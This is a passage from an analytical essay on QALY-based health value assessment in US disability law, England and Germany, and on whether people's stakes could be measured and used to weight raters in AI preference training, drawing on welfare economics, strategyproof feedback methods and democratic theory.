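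Opponents and defenders of value assessment both tried to change the draft rule. Families USA (2024), a consumer health organisation, asked HHS to state that payers could use the equal value of life years gained, which counts every patient's added years equally. Some disability organisations wanted the rule to prohibit measures of quality of life as well. They argued that a questionnaire that lowers someone's score for being unable to walk devalues disabled people whether or not a treatment prolongs their lives.

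DREDF's *ICER Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021) argued that reporting the equal-value measure alongside the QALY would not make the QALY lawful. The National Council on Disability was more open to modifying the QALY, and a later brief from the Council lists the equal-value measure, health years in total and GRACE as possible alternatives, although some of these are modified QALYs. Opponents of the QALY therefore disagree about whether the problem is how it values added years of life or the use of any numerical rating of life with a disability.

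Later attacks on the 2024 rule have concerned other matters. In May 2026 HHS postponed the deadlines for making websites accessible, in *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026). On 31 August HHS and the states suing over the rule jointly asked a court to strike out the passages on serving disabled people in their communities. DREDF (2026) condemned the agreement but noted that it left the rest of the rule alone. The case ended in a rollback of those protections, according to News From The States' *After states sue, Trump administration walks away from disability rights enforcement* (2026).

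DREDF reported that HHS issued a further change on 30 October, which excludes most cases of gender dysphoria from the definition of disability. HHS's December 2025 proposal had revised only the paragraph containing that definition. None of these changes altered the section on value assessment, so it remains in force.

That section could apply to AI systems, because it covers any "measure, assessment, or tool". Suppose a hospital that receives HHS money uses an AI system to choose which patients to refer for surgery, and the developer trained the system with influence weights based on QALYs. If the system ranked a disabled patient lower because her added years counted for less, she could argue that the hospital had broken the rule. The duty falls on the hospital because it receives the money, no matter who built the system.

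### Two bills and the coalition behind them

House Republicans tried to extend the ban to every federal health programme. Their bill, H.R. 485, passed the House by 211 votes to 208 in February 2024. Axios reported in *House approves ban on disputed measure for valuing treatments* that the vote followed party lines and that Democratic opposition made progress in the Senate unlikely. The Senate never passed the bill.

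The vote is a poor guide to what politicians think of QALYs, because the bill also cut a fund for public health. The Biden administration called the bill a backdoor attempt to weaken public health programmes. The Washington Examiner's *House votes to ban use of 'quality-adjusted life years'* reports that Frank Pallone, a senior Democrat, made the same complaint and said the bill would give drug companies a "blank check". Democrats wrote the Medicare ban in 2010, so many of those voting against the bill belonged to the party that first restricted QALYs.

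In June 2025, Kat Cammack, a Republican from Florida, introduced a successor, the *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* (2025), or H.R. 3864. The House referred it to two committees, where it remained in June 2026. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027.

| Measure | Whom it covers | What it restricts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act, 2010 | Medicare and a research institute | Cost per QALY as a threshold | In force |
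| Inflation Reduction Act, 2022 | Medicare when it negotiates drug prices | Evidence used to value extending some people's lives less | In force |
| Section 504 rule, 2024 | Organisations that receive HHS money | Discounting life extension for disability in order to deny or limit services | In force |
| H.R. 485, 2024 | All federal health programmes | QALYs and similar measures | Passed by the House only |
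| H.R. 3864, 2025 | All federal health programmes | QALYs and similar measures | In committee in June 2026 |

Many supporters of the bills have personal reasons. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who wrote H.R. 485, spoke about her son, who has Down syndrome, during the debate. Tony Coelho, a former Democratic congressman and one of the main sponsors of the Americans with Disabilities Act, also supported the bill. More than 100 organisations have signed the *Open Letter Rejecting QALY*, which objects that insurers can use such measures to justify restricting treatment for sicker, older or disabled people.

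Drug companies benefit from the same policy, because an agency that cannot compare prices with health gains has a weaker case for demanding a discount. Critics often suspect that the industry is behind the campaign. Coelho chairs the Partnership to Improve Patient Care, which organises much of the campaign and also opposes plans to link American drug prices to the lower prices paid abroad. Both positions would help drug companies, but that does not show that the industry funds the campaign. Industry money also cannot explain the whole movement, because disability advocates had opposed QALYs for more than 20 years by the time of the Council's report.

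The plans to link American drug prices to foreign ones also show how a ban can fail. The federal agency that runs Medicare proposed two schemes that would use drug prices in 19 other countries as a reference. Coelho cites OHE research showing that 18 of those countries use QALYs in decisions about value and pricing. A price that NICE obtained using QALYs could then lower what Medicare pays, even though no American official had calculated a QALY. Similarly, an AI company that trains its model on another model's judgements adopts whatever influence weights shaped those judgements, even if its own policy is to count everyone equally.

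### England raises its limit

While American politicians argued about banning QALYs, the British government raised the amount England's health service would pay for one. In December 2025 it announced that the range NICE uses would rise from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000 from April 2026 (NICE, 2025). NICE says no earlier government had changed its standard limit in the 26 years since it was founded.

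The government said the increase was meant to make Britain more attractive to pharmaceutical companies. It was also part of a trade agreement in which the United States promised to exempt British medicines from tariffs. NICE expects the increase to let it recommend three to five more medicines or new uses a year, on top of the current 70 or so.

The higher limit does not address the charge of discrimination. For a drug that adds one year of life and has no other effects, the highest acceptable extra cost rises from £30,000 to £35,000 for patients in full health, and from £12,000 to £14,000 for patients with a weight of 0.4. An added year for the second group is still valued at 40% of an added year for the first.

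When the health service pays for an expensive treatment, other patients may lose health. Claxton and colleagues estimated in *Methods for the Estimation of the NICE Cost Effectiveness Threshold* (2015) that the service gained one QALY for about every £13,000 it spent on existing care. If that is still roughly right and the budget does not grow, each QALY bought at £35,000 means losing about 2.7 QALYs elsewhere. Those patients are hard to identify, since they are people who wait longer for an operation or see a nurse less often, so England's rationing is also partly hidden, even though NICE publishes its decisions.

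NICE publishes much more of its reasoning than American insurers do. Before adopting the new value set in 2026, it held a public consultation and released an equality assessment in which it acknowledged that some disabled people would probably lose out. Critics can use such documents to challenge NICE, whereas an American patient may never learn that their insurer privately relied on QALYs.

### Germany compares treatments within one disease

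Germany has largely avoided the QALY without a public fight over banning it. When a company launches a new drug there, a committee representing doctors, hospitals and insurers grades how much the drug improves on existing treatment for the same condition. The committee considers survival, symptoms, side effects and quality of life, but does not have to combine them into one number. The insurers' national association then negotiates a price with the company.

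Germany's institute for assessing treatments also developed a method called the efficiency frontier. Analysts plot the existing treatments for one condition on a graph of cost against benefit and join the best-value ones with a line. Suppose an older painkiller costs €1,000 and lowers pain by 10 points, and a newer one costs €3,000 and lowers it by 20. Each extra point of relief from the newer drug costs €200. At that rate, a new drug that lowers pain by 25 points would be worth up to €3,000 + 5 × €200 = €4,000.

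The method never compares a pain patient with a cancer patient, so it cannot rank one below the other because of a disability. But if companies have overcharged for older drugs, the method carries those high prices over to new ones. It also cannot determine whether a government should spend more on pain or on cancer, so someone has to decide that another way. Germany has seldom used the method.

In AI training, a developer following the German approach would compare answers within each group of users but never compare one group's gains with another's. The developer could find the best answer for pain patients and the best answer for worried parents, but the approach would not help when a single chatbot has to give both groups the same answer.

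### Why the countries diverged

One explanation is that England has a single public payer. Its health service has a tax-funded budget, so money NICE refuses to spend on a poor-value drug can help other patients. When an American insurer refuses a drug, the savings may go to shareholders or employers, so patients have little reason to accept the refusal as fair.

Oregon and the Netherlands don't fit this explanation well. Oregon planned to use its savings to cover poor people who had no insurance, but HHS still rejected the plan. The Netherlands uses QALYs even though it has competing private insurers. A single payer probably makes the metric easier to defend, but a country can use QALYs without one.

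Openness may have helped NICE keep public trust, but it explains less about why health metrics were kept or banned than NICE's example suggests. Oregon's commission held public hearings, surveyed residents and published its rankings, yet this did not protect it and gave its opponents plenty to criticise. NICE had relied on QALYs for more than two decades before its consultation and equality assessment.

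Drug companies have pressed for higher prices in both countries. In England, where NICE's role is well established, they worked to raise the limit and change the rules around the QALY. In the United States, they had more to gain from preventing a similar agency from being created. Their pressure may therefore have strengthened the American ban, but it played no obvious part in HHS's refusal of Oregon's plan, which disability and anti-abortion groups had opposed.

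Civil-rights law mattered in Oregon, but general laws against discrimination do not automatically prohibit a rule that applies equally to everyone and affects disabled people more. In *Alexander v. Choate* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld Tennessee's decision to cut the number of hospital days Medicaid covered from 20 a year to 14. About 27% of disabled patients who used a hospital needed more than 14 days, compared with 8% of other patients. The Court upheld the limit because disabled patients had the same access to the 14 days as everyone else.

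British law lets an organisation justify a rule that puts disabled people at a disadvantage, as NICE did for its new value set. The American statutes on QALYs do not, and this is the clearest legal difference between the two countries. Medicare cannot justify valuing a disabled person's added year less by showing how much health other patients would gain, because Congress ruled out weighing gains against losses.

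Timing may explain why Congress was able to ban QALYs. Medicare did not depend on them at the time, so the ban did not take a treatment from any identifiable patient or force officials to replace a working system. If Parliament banned the QALY now, NICE would need another way to make about 70 decisions a year. With so few countries to compare, this explanation remains a guess, but it fits the sequence of events better than the others. AI developers considering stake-weighting are closer to Medicare's position in 2010, since no group of users relies on such weights yet and a legislature could prohibit them with little visible disruption.

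## Could people's stakes in an AI system be measured?

Officials in England and the United States were arguing about an existing metric. Nobody has an equivalent for people's stakes in an AI system, so a developer who wanted to weight raters by their stakes would have to build one. The EQ-5D is an obvious model, and a measure of stakes would need the same five components that its designers needed.

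| Component | EQ-5D | Stakes in a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Description of outcomes | Five areas of health | Anything the answers might affect, such as health, work, savings or friendships |
| Common unit | A year in full health | Possibly days of healthy life, life satisfaction or money |
| Trade-off question | How many years would you give up for full health? | What would you give up to get behaviour X instead of Y? |
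| Sample | Members of the public | Raters, users or everyone the system affects |
| Rule for combining answers | Average them into a weight for each state | Add each person's stake to the side they favour |

EQ-5D assigns weights to health states, but a stake belongs to the person who reports it and increases her own influence.

### Three users and two behaviours

Suppose a developer has to choose behaviour X or Y for everybody, and asks three users how many days of healthy life they would give up to get the one they prefer. User 1 would give up 10 days for X. Users 2 and 3 would each give up 2 days for Y. Adding the days favours X by 10 to 4, but giving each user one vote favours Y by two to one. Scaling each user's preferences to a range of 0 to 1 also favours Y, because with only two options each user's preferred behaviour scores 1 and the other 0.

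Now suppose user 1 learns that she has 20 days to live. She still wants X, but she would give up only 1 day for it because she needs the others to say goodbye to her family. X then loses by 4 days to 1. Even NICE's largest severity multiplier would raise her 1 day to only 1.7.

Her answer depends on two quantities:

days offered = value of X to her / value of a day to her.

If X is worth 10 units of welfare to her and an ordinary day is worth 1, she offers 10 days. If each of her last days is worth 10 units, she offers only 1 day, although X is worth as much to her as before. Her stake may also have shrunk, since she has only 20 days in which to benefit from X. The developer cannot tell from her answer whether her days have become more valuable or her stake has shrunk. Setting a healthy year at 1 for everyone, as health economists do, would mean assuming that her stake has shrunk.

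The developer could instead measure each sacrifice as a share of the time a person has left. If users 2 and 3 expect to live another 40 years, 2 days are about 0.014% of their remaining lives, while 1 day is 5% of user 1's.

| Unit | For X | For Y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 1 | 2 | Y |
| Days, before user 1's illness | 10 | 4 | X |
| Days, after user 1's diagnosis | 1 | 4 | Y |
| Share of remaining life, after the diagnosis | 5% | 0.03% | X |

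The last two rows use the same answers from users and differ only in the unit. Shares of remaining life are hardly safer than days, because on that scale user 1 would outweigh about 365 people like user 2. A developer who picked the unit after seeing the answers could decide which user gets more weight.

### Life satisfaction as a broader unit

Counting healthy days leaves out much of what a chatbot can affect. Some economists prefer to measure life satisfaction instead, by asking people to rate theirs on a scale from 0 to 10. A wellbeing-adjusted life year (WELLBY) is one point on that scale for one person for one year. If advice helps someone repair a friendship and raises their score from 5 to 6 for two years, it produces 2 WELLBYs, though it may produce no QALYs.

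WELLBYs count every point of life satisfaction equally. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the public agrees. The study surveyed 300 people in the UK, with quotas for age, sex and party support. Participants rated the life satisfaction of five imaginary people, from A, who loves her job and sees her family often, to E, who is too ill to work and always lonely. The median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. A, B and C are all healthy, so a QALY analysis could give each a weight of 1 despite the four-point gap between A and C.

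Participants also considered standard gambles, which some of them faced before giving the ratings and others afterwards. In one, they could keep B's life for certain or take a chance of A's life that carried a risk p of C's life. The researchers started p at 1 in 2 and lowered it in steps, to 1 in 5, 1 in 10 and eventually 1 in a million, until the participant accepted. At the highest acceptable risk,

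value of B = p × value of C + (1 − p) × value of A,

so the fall from B to C matters (1 − p)/p times as much as the rise from B to A. Participants typically refused even odds and accepted 1 in 5, which the researchers converted into a ratio of 2.2. When participants chose as policymakers for a whole population, the typical ratio was 4 for gambles that did not involve death. Cooper and colleagues found that 79% of participants disliked risk for themselves and 87% disliked inequality between people, regardless of their politics.

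If the public is right, a developer who adds up WELLBYs will give too little weight to people who might become worse off. The researchers estimated that participants would accept an equal society with average life satisfaction 0.46 to 1.76 points below the UK's average of 7.45. But people tend to overreact to small probabilities, and adjusting for this reduced the range to 0.30 to 0.74 points.

The steps in these gambles are also too coarse for stakes in a chatbot. For someone with 40 years to live, giving up 10 days is roughly equivalent to accepting a 1 in 1,460 risk of immediate death, and giving up 2 days is roughly equivalent to accepting a 1 in 7,300 risk. Before user 1 fell ill, all three users would therefore have refused a risk of 1 in 1,000 and accepted 1 in 10,000. The survey would have recorded the same stake for all three, and Y would have won. Finer steps could distinguish their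 stakes, but only if people can tell such small risks apart.

A direct question about life satisfaction would do no better, because people answer in whole points. For someone whose satisfaction is 8, 10 days of life amount to about 0.2 WELLBYs and 2 days to about 0.04. Researchers also have to decide where to place being dead on the scale. Cooper and colleagues cite an earlier study whose participants put it at about 2. If being dead is 0, an added year is worth twice as much for someone at 8 as for someone at 4, and if it is 2, three times as much. Either way, an unhappy person's added year counts for less, so WELLBYs can be accused of discrimination, as QALYs can.

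Cooper and colleagues also had to combine values from participants who differed widely in how much they cared. To give everyone equal "voting" power, they divided each person's values by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the values are. This stops a few extremely cautious people from dominating the average, but it removes any difference in how much people have at stake.

### What people would pay

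Money is easier to divide into small amounts than life satisfaction. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) collected more than 25,000 judgements from five raters, who said how much they would pay to replace one chatbot answer with a better one. Raters reported that this took only 6–10% longer than choosing the better answer. In one high-value example, the worse answer was a spreadsheet error message. In a low-value example, both answers were accurate, but the better one was more formal and informative.

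Measuring stakes in money favours rich people because they can pay more. Suppose a user on half the median income would pay $10 for X and a user on twice the median would pay $40 for Y. Unweighted dollars favour Y. With the income weights from the 2023 American guidance, the $10 counts as 26 and the $40 as 15, which favours X. A different exponent in the weighting formula could favour Y again.

To adjust for differences between raters, Whitfill and Slocum divided each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation. Suppose a patient values three improvements at $20, $40 and $60, and a casual user values the same three at $2, $4 and $6. After the division, both have values of 1, 2 and 3. This removes any advantage the patient had from being rich, but it also removes her higher stake. That didn't matter for their purposes, because they treated the ratings as evidence about the developer's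 own preferences and were not trying to settle a conflict between people. Their raters also never had to pay the amounts they gave, so giving a large amount cost them nothing.

### Ratings, response times and hours of use

A developer could ask raters to rate how much better one answer is than another on a scale from 1 to 5. Whitfill and Slocum object that a 5 does not mean five times as much as a 1. Raters also use scales differently. Asking everyone to rate the same imaginary cases, as Cooper and colleagues did, helps correct for that, but it doesn't stop a rater from exaggerating on purpose.

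Response time requires no extra question. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) relies on evidence that people choose faster when they have a stronger preference, and its method beat methods that used choices alone in tests on images. In the usual model of this process, evidence for one option builds up with random noise until it reaches a threshold. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a version in which

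strength of preference = (share choosing A − share choosing B) / (2 × average response time).

Raising the strength of a preference from 3 to 6 barely changes a rater's choices, but in this model it cuts the average response time from 0.15 to 0.08 units. Using response times could therefore restore some of the influence that people with firm preferences lose in ordinary RLHF.

But a fast choice may only mean that the comparison was easy. Whitfill and Slocum describe two pairs of answers on which nearly everyone would agree, one where the worse answer has an obvious spelling mistake and another where it gives dangerous medical advice. A rater can spot the spelling mistake in a second but may have to read the medical advice twice, so response times could make the spelling mistake look more serious. *ResponseRank* (2025), which also considers agreement among raters and stated ratings as signals,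 acknowledges that researchers still lack a robust way to check whether a model has learned how strong people's preferences are.

Hours of use are easy to record but a poor guide to stakes. Someone who plays word games with a chatbot for four hours a day may have less at stake than someone who asks it once about chest pain. Usage records also omit people who are affected by the system but never use it, such as a patient whose nurse consults it.

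The developer could instead ask experts how much harm a bad answer might do. This doesn't depend on what users say about themselves, and disability weights could supply part of the scale. But the probability of harm is hard to estimate. Suppose a fatal dosing mistake takes away 30 QALYs. If one user in 10,000 would make the mistake after reading the answer, the average loss is about 1 day of healthy life per user, and if one in 1,000 would, it is about 11 days. The developer rarely learns what users did next, so uncertainty about the probability could alone be larger than the difference between user 1 and the other two.

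### The heart-transplant study

Asking people about results instead of individual decisions removes part of this difficulty. Earlier studies of organ allocation had asked people which of two patients should get an organ. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) objected to this approach in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. They instead asked 26 people from academic communities to compare the results of whole allocation systems. For example, one option might mean 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list but 55 fewer transplants for people from disadvantaged areas.

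The comparisons covered six outcomes, including years of life gained, survival on the waiting list and the distance hearts travel. An algorithm chose each comparison to rule out as many sets of weights as possible, so participants needed only about 40 on average. The fitted weights correctly predicted 76% of participants' answers to ten further questions. The average weights were 0.37 for years of life gained, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list and 0.04 for distance.

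Zilberstein and colleagues used these averages to design an allocation policy and tested it on American records from 2019. The policy achieved 95% of the best score possible with hindsight, measured by the participants' weights, compared with 66% for the current American policy. A simpler policy, which gave each heart to whoever would gain the most years, achieved 92% without using the survey. The detailed weights made only a modest difference in this case.

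The averaging step again removes people's stakes. Multiplying all of someone's weights by ten would change none of their choices, so comparisons can't reveal the weights' overall size, and the researchers had to scale everyone's weights to the same size before averaging them. Suppose survival and distance affect a patient's welfare with weights of 80 and 20, and a hospital administrator's with weights of 1 and 4. Scaling each pair to add up to 1 gives 0.8 and 0.2 for the patient and 0.2 and 0.8 for the administrator, so the two outcomes have equal weight on average. Without the scaling, survival would get 77% of the total weight. Equal influence also makes sense when participants are advising on a public policy rather than reporting what they personally stand to lose.

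An AI developer could copy the focus on outcomes, because patients know how much untreated pain matters to them even if they can't tell which answer would relieve it. But someone would then have to predict which outcomes each of the AI's behaviours will produce. Zilberstein and colleagues had a simulator that used transplant records going back to 1987, whereas a chatbot developer has nothing similar for most of what users ask.

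### Values in medical AI

Developers might expect to find usable measurements first in medicine. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) reviewed how medical models come to embody particular values. *How To Put The Missing Human Values Back Into AI*, the outline of an American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) panel on that review, notes that the values may come from patients, health care providers or third parties. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) tested how far a language model reflects a chosen set of values when deciding which patients to treat first. It also pointed out that no single set of preferences could serve as the universal standard.

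Later work has concentrated on detecting the values that models already apply. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, wrote 50 medical dilemmas, each with two reasonable recommendations. In one, a doctor can hold a psychiatric patient against her will, which may protect her but overrides her wishes. For each recommendation, the researchers recorded whether it promoted (+1), violated (−1) or did not affect (0) each of four principles: respecting the patient's wishes, doing good, avoiding harm and being fair. They then estimated the weights from the choices of 25 doctors and 12 language models, using

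log-odds of choosing the first recommendation = Σ (weight of principle × difference between the two recommendations on that principle).

Most of the models' priorities fell within the range of the doctors'. But each model usually gave the same recommendation when it received the same case again, even where the doctors were sharply divided. Chandak and colleagues warn that a single widely used model would apply its own priorities to a very large number of patients.

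These weights apply to principles, so they don't show which patient has more to lose. The study also shows how hard it is to describe outcomes. When other doctors labelled the same recommendations, pairs of them agreed only 59% of the time on how a recommendation affected a principle. In most disagreements, one doctor saw an effect and the other saw none. A developer who used such labels to calculate people's stakes would carry those disagreements into the results.

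The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* describes a proposal to label medical AI tools, led by Isaac Kohane, who also co-wrote the 2024 review and the study of dilemmas. A label could show that a tool favours saving money or aggressive treatment. This would help a hospital choose between tools, but would not measure how much each patient stood to gain from the choice.

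### When people gain by exaggerating

Someone who exaggerates in an EQ-5D survey slightly changes a national average, but if a developer adds up reported stakes, they can change the model in their own favour. Users 2 and 3 would win by claiming 6 days each, since 12 is more than user 1's 10. User 1 could then claim 20. Nobody actually loses any days, so nothing stops the claims from growing. Cooper and colleagues raise the same worry about reports of wellbeing in policymaking and in AI training data.

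*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proved that a single dishonest rater can ruin the result of an existing method that maximises total welfare. In the paper's example, the rater exaggerates a preference about a feature that matters to nobody, which pulls the model towards what the rater wants on other features. The paper also proved that a method that gives raters no reason to lie may achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible welfare, where k is the number of raters. In this worst case, the method follows one rater whom everyone else opposes. The result means that no method can be both perfectly safe from exaggeration and always close to the best possible welfare.

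Their own method estimates each rater's preferences separately, allows for uncertainty in those estimates, and takes the median on each feature instead of the average. Under further assumptions about the raters, the data and the behaviours available, raters have little to gain by lying, and the result approaches the best one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow.

A median would not help user 1. If days for X are positive and days for Y are negative, the three answers are +10, −2 and −2. The average is +2, which favours X, but the median is −2, which favours Y. The median would still be −2 if user 1 answered 1,000 days, whether she was exaggerating or telling the truth. The strategyproof rules in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* have the same limitation, because they use only the direction of each person's preference.

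Economists can take the size of each stake into account and still discourage lying by charging people for the losses they impose on others. Suppose user 2 claims 9 days instead of 2, so that Y wins by 11 to 10. Without his claim, X would have won by 10 to 2, so the other two users lose a net 8 days because of him. He then owes 8 days for a behaviour that is worth 2 to him, and would have done better to tell the truth. But people cannot hand over days of their lives, so they would have to pay in money, which again gives rich people an advantage. Kleine Buening and colleagues add that such payments are often impractical.

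A developer could also give each rater 100 points to divide among many topics. A rater who exaggerated their stake in painkillers would have fewer points left for other topics. The points would show which topics matter most to each person, but not whether one person has more at stake overall than another, because everyone gets the same number.

### Weighting questions instead of people

Even an honest and accurate measure of each person's stake would be a clumsy way to set their influence, because one person's stakes vary so much between questions. Suppose a serious question has a stake of 20 units and an ordinary one a stake of 1. Out of every 100 questions, a pain patient asks 10 serious ones and a casual user asks 1, so their average stakes are 2.9 and 1.19 units. Weighting people by these averages would give the patient about 2.4 times as much influence over everything, including jokes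 and recipes. It would also give the casual user less say about chest pain, although both might have the same amount at stake.

Weighting people also requires sensitive information about them. To count user 1 properly, the developer would need to know that she is dying. European data protection law generally allows the use of health information only on specific grounds, such as explicit consent. People with a lot to lose may have the best reasons to refuse, such as hiding an illness from an employer or a pregnancy from a violent partner. If the developer gave a standard weight to everyone who refused, it would undercount some of the people with the highest stakes.

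The developer can avoid much of this by weighting the question. Whitfill and Slocum designed their method for that purpose. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, and model B improves the style of two other answers, improvements worth 0.2 each. Counting wins favours B by two to one, while adding the values favours A by 100 to 0.4. Trade-offs between questions do occur. In one run of ordinary preference training, 27% of the test questions had a worse fit at the end than at the start.

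In a test with 401 cases, raters compared two models that differed on only three questions. 90% of the time, the method that used payments put more weight on the model the rater preferred, compared with 83% for standard training. When Whitfill and Slocum trained a chatbot on the payment data, it favoured the better answer about as often as one trained on simple choices (51.6% and 51.1%). Weighting each case by what raters would pay widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%. Training on payments did worse on style (56% against 67%), as one would expect if it shifted effort to more important questions. The gains are modest, but they didn't require deciding that anyone's interests count for more than anyone else's.

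Weighting some questions more heavily than others would not settle the painkiller case. Giving painkiller questions ten times the weight turns 425 choices for answer A and 575 for answer B into 4,250 and 5,750, so B still wins. Such weights help a developer decide which answers to get right, but not whose view should prevail when people disagree about an answer.

The developer could deal with that disagreement by choosing raters for each type of question in proportion to how often people like them ask it. In the painkiller case, 90% of patients and 40% of casual users prefer A. If patients ask a share s of painkiller questions, A's support is

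0.9s + 0.4(1 − s),

which exceeds one half when s is more than 20%. If patients ask 60% of these questions, A wins with 70%. On questions about party games, the same patients would have no extra influence. The developer wouldn't need to know how much anyone suffers, only which groups ask which questions, although even that may involve inferring people's health from their conversations.

A company could also exploit this rule by flooding the system with questions, so the developer would have to limit how much any one account counts. Frequency is a poor measure of stakes when a few people rarely ask a question but depend heavily on the answer. The teenager who might find the tablets at home never asks about painkillers, so his safety would depend on what other people choose for him or on a limit the developer sets separately.

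## Who may decide that some people count for more?

Even if a developer could measure everyone's stake accurately, it would still have to justify giving some people more influence over the model than others, and justify being the one to decide how much more. Political philosophers disagree about a similar question, whether people with more to gain or lose in an election should have more votes.

### Influence in proportion to stakes

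In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) argue that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. On this view, one person, one vote suits national elections because citizens have roughly equal stakes in them. Democracies already use other rules for other decisions. A town decides local matters without a national vote, and no majority may tell an individual where to live or what to think.

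Their main argument is that equal votes fail to show equal respect when stakes are very unequal, because people who are hardly affected can then control those with the most to lose.

*The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) gives an example with three people and three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to one person, who wants it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. Suppose that a proposal gives 10 units to the person who wants it and leaves each of the others 1 unit worse off. With one vote each, all three proposals lose by two to one and nobody gains anything. If votes are instead proportional to stakes, each proposal passes by 10 to 2, and each person gains 10 − 1 − 1 = 8 units from the three together.

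Nobody in this example has more influence overall, since each person has the most say on one proposal and little on the others. The political theorists Goodin and Tanasoca would make equal overall influence a rule, giving everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. Someone with a lot at stake in many decisions would then have less voting power to use on each. Angell and Huseby would instead set her weight separately for each decision, so she could have more influence in total than other people.

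Brighouse and Fleurbaey also prove a result about choosing between two options, x and y. Let Iᵢ(x) measure how well option x serves person i's interests. Give each person a voting weight of

|Iᵢ(x) − Iᵢ(y)|,

which is the size of the difference the choice makes to them. If everyone votes for the option that serves them better, the winner is always the option with the larger total. Someone might object that anyone who knew the weights would already know the best option, so there would be no need to vote. But the weights give only the size of each person's stake, and the votes reveal which option each person is better off with. A developer could know that painkiller advice matters a great deal to pain patients without knowing which answer they need.

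Under this principle, stakes depend on a person's interests, so feeling strongly is not enough to earn extra votes. Somebody therefore has to say what people's interests are. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept this and would take the measure from a theory of social justice. But people who disagree about justice will also disagree about stakes, so whoever chooses the theory may settle the result before anyone votes.

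Brighouse and Fleurbaey themselves mention a case where an argument from stakes went badly. Older voting systems excluded people without property, partly on the grounds that political decisions concerned only taxpayers. This shut out poor people who had a great deal to lose.

### People who never rate an answer

Weighting raters by their stakes gives no influence to people who are not raters, such as the teenager who might find painkillers at home. Under the affected-interests principle, everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. In an influential 2007 article, Robert Goodin concluded that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them (summarised in Fung and Gray, *The All-Affected Principle*, 2024).

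The principle does not say how much influence each person should have. Fung and Gray find it more natural to make influence proportional to the effect on each person, though they admit this is harder to put into practice. Goodin points out in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024) that citizens have the same single vote on all their country's laws, even though some laws affect them more than others, and suggests extending that practice to larger electorates.

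The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, because it is unclear who counts as affected. Suppose a man is drowning and a passer-by buys a candy bar instead of saving him. If the purchase affects the drowning man, almost any purchase affects people in poverty whom the money could have helped, and they would all be entitled to a say. An AI developer would face the same difficulty with people who would have benefited from a feature it never built.

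People can also have a say without having a vote. Canada can negotiate with the United States over acid rain without Canadians voting in American elections. For people who cannot represent themselves, Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that trustees exercise those people's share of power. A child-safety organisation could act as the teenager's trustee, although the developer would have to decide how much influence to give it.

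### The case for an equal say

The philosopher Thomas Christiano defends equal votes on the grounds that citizens have an interest in being able to see that their society treats them as equals. Citizens disagree about justice, and they are biased and often mistaken about one another's interests. Anyone can check that each person has one vote, but a person whose vote counts for a fifth of someone else's has to trust whoever estimated the stakes.

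Unequal votes may also be insulting. *Rights Theory, Democracy* (2016), a critical essay, quotes Christiano's view that people who disregard a democratic law put their own judgement and interests above those of their fellow citizens. A casual user given a low weight might feel that the developer had put its own judgement and interests above hers.

Supporters of proportional influence can reply that having a larger stake does not make anyone superior. People in a hospital waiting room rarely feel insulted when a patient with a heart attack goes first. But that patient only gets treated sooner, whereas a rater whose judgments get extra weight helps decide what answers other people get.

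Christiano's theory does not require equal votes everywhere. *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (Christiano, 2011) says that equal votes are especially suitable where people have equal stakes. Christiano argues that citizens of a modern state often do, because nearly all of their basic interests depend on the same laws, courts and schools. Chatbot users' interests are not connected in that way, so the theory does not entitle each user to an equal vote on painkiller advice. It does suggest testing unequal weights by asking whether the people with less influence can see that the developer still treats them as equals.

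*Equality, Bias, and the Right to an Equal Say* argues that a two-stage voting system could pass Christiano's tests even if it gave people unequal votes. A developer might first let all users vote equally on a rule, such as extra influence for people with a relevant illness, and then apply the rule that won. Everyone could see where the weights came from, but the healthy majority could vote to give patients no extra influence.

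The strongest practical reason for equal votes is that people who set weights may abuse them. John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated citizens extra votes, but critics answer that any test of expertise tends to select people who share the same biases. Manski (2025) warns in *What is the General Welfare* that economists sometimes choose a formula for social welfare because it supports a policy they already favour. An AI company would also be tempted to describe its best-paying customers as the people with the most at stake. Giving each rater one vote reduces the opportunity for such abuse, although the company would still choose the raters and the answers they compare.

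### Priority to people who are worse off

Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem also allows a developer to favour people whose lives are going badly. The voting weight becomes

|f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|,

where f rises more slowly as people become better off. If f is the square root, raising someone from 16 to 25 counts as 5 − 4 = 1, and raising someone from 81 to 100 counts as 10 − 9 = 1. The worse-off person's gain of 9 units has the same weight as the better-off person's gain of 19. NICE's extra weight for severe illness rests on a similar idea.

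Angell and Huseby object that votes exist to give people control over their own lives, so voting weights should depend only on how much a decision affects each person, even if social justice is important. Yet they also think this control matters more to people who have little of it, and they use this to explain why a poor community's interest in keeping a traditional site could outweigh a billionaire's investment. Their view therefore still gives disadvantaged people some of the priority that Angell and Huseby reject.

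To give priority to the worse off, the developer must also say who is worse off. A disabled user who is content with her life may welcome more influence but object to being told that she got it because her life is going badly.

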